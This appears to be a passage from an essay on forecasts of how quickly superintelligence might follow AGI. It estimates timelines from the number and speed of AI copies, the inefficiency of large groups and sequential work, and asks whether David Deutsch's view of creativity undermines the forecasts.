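The simplest assumption is that each AI stays at the level of a human expert in every field and works at human speed, while the number of copies grows with effective compute. Reaching Genewein and colleagues' threshold then depends only on the number of copies. Suppose the human group has 10,000 experts, who do 100,000 years of work in ten years. A company would need 100,000 copies to do the same amount of work in one year.

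| Copies that the company can run at first | Years to reach 100,000 copies at tenfold growth | Years at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

The AI is equally capable in every row. The interval ranges from zero to more than eight years depending only on how many copies the company can run at first and how fast that number grows.

Changing the definition has a similar effect. If a machine only has to beat any one person at each task, a few copies of the expert-level AI might qualify as a superintelligence on the first day. If it must be so capable that people can add nothing useful to its work, more copies might never be enough, because a person could still notice an idea that all the copies had missed.

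The interval also depends on how capable the first AGI is. Genewein and colleagues' AGI is only about as intelligent as a median person, and 100,000 people with no training in physics couldn't replace 10,000 physicists. The intervals in the table start when the copies reach expert level, which could be some time after the first AGI.

The first AGI will probably run as more than one copy. To count as Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman AI researcher, for example, an AI must be able to run as 30 copies for every human researcher at the company, each working 30 times as fast as a human, on only 5 per cent of the company's computers. That is equivalent to 900 workers per human researcher, so a company with 112 researchers would have the equivalent of more than 100,000 workers as soon as it reached this milestone, though only for AI research.

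The calculation assumes that doubling the number of copies doubles their output, but large groups often duplicate work or wait for one another. Suppose output grows only with the square root of the number of workers, for both people and copies, so that four times as many workers produce twice as much. Doing the experts' work ten times as fast then requires 100 times as many workers, or a million copies. If the number of copies starts at one and grows tenfold each year, reaching a million takes six years instead of five.

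Sequential work is a bigger problem. Suppose two of the experts' ten years consist of steps that each depend on the one before, as when mathematicians have to prove one result before they know which to try next. Copies that think at human speed would need at least two years to finish the project, so even a billion of them would miss the one-year deadline.

Faster copies can shorten this kind of work. A company could run 10,000 copies at ten times human speed, for the same 100,000 years of work per year. They would be like the human group sped up tenfold, so they would finish in a year without any assumption about how well larger groups work together. But speed is harder to increase than the number of copies, because a company can run more copies by adding chips, while making each copy think faster may require better chips or a different design. Thinking faster also doesn't help if the two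 years are spent waiting for a medical trial.

### What the forecasts mean if Deutsch is right

Someone who accepts Deutsch's argument can still take most of these forecasts seriously, because the superintelligence they predict requires only a difference in degree. Genewein and colleagues' threshold is the clearest case, since enough fast copies could meet it. The Metaculus question requires even less, since its superintelligent AI only has to match the best human at each task.

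The AI Futures Project's ASI also differs from humans in degree, because the researchers define it by extending a scale of human skill. A follower of Deutsch would have more doubts about the route they predict to it. An automated coder could be a very good tool without being an AGI in his sense, but choosing research directions and interpreting surprising results seems close to what he calls creativity. If current AI systems lack it, their research taste might stop improving before it reached the human level, and the trend in programming wouldn't help predict when someone would find the missing idea.

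Halstead cites some evidence on this point. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks whose answers the researchers could check. Deutsch's supporters could reply that such tasks test judgement within existing ideas rather than the creation of new explanations. That reply would be harder to make if AI systems began to choose new research programmes that succeeded.

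The AI Impacts answers are harder to interpret, because "vastly better than humans at all professions" can be read in different ways. A respondent who pictured a surgeon that makes fewer mistakes, or an engineer that finishes a year's work in a day, was forecasting something Deutsch can accept. Another may have pictured machines with ideas that people could no more understand than a dog could understand algebra. If Deutsch is right, no such machine can exist, so there is no interval to estimate. Both kinds of answer went into the same median. Turner's prediction has the same ambiguity, but he also said that AI was already "in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics, which suggests that he was thinking of performance.

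None of the forecasts that give an interval explicitly requires a mind that can understand things humans never could. Deutsch's followers would have to reject any forecast that did, whatever its date, even if they agreed that machines could outperform whole research fields within a few years.
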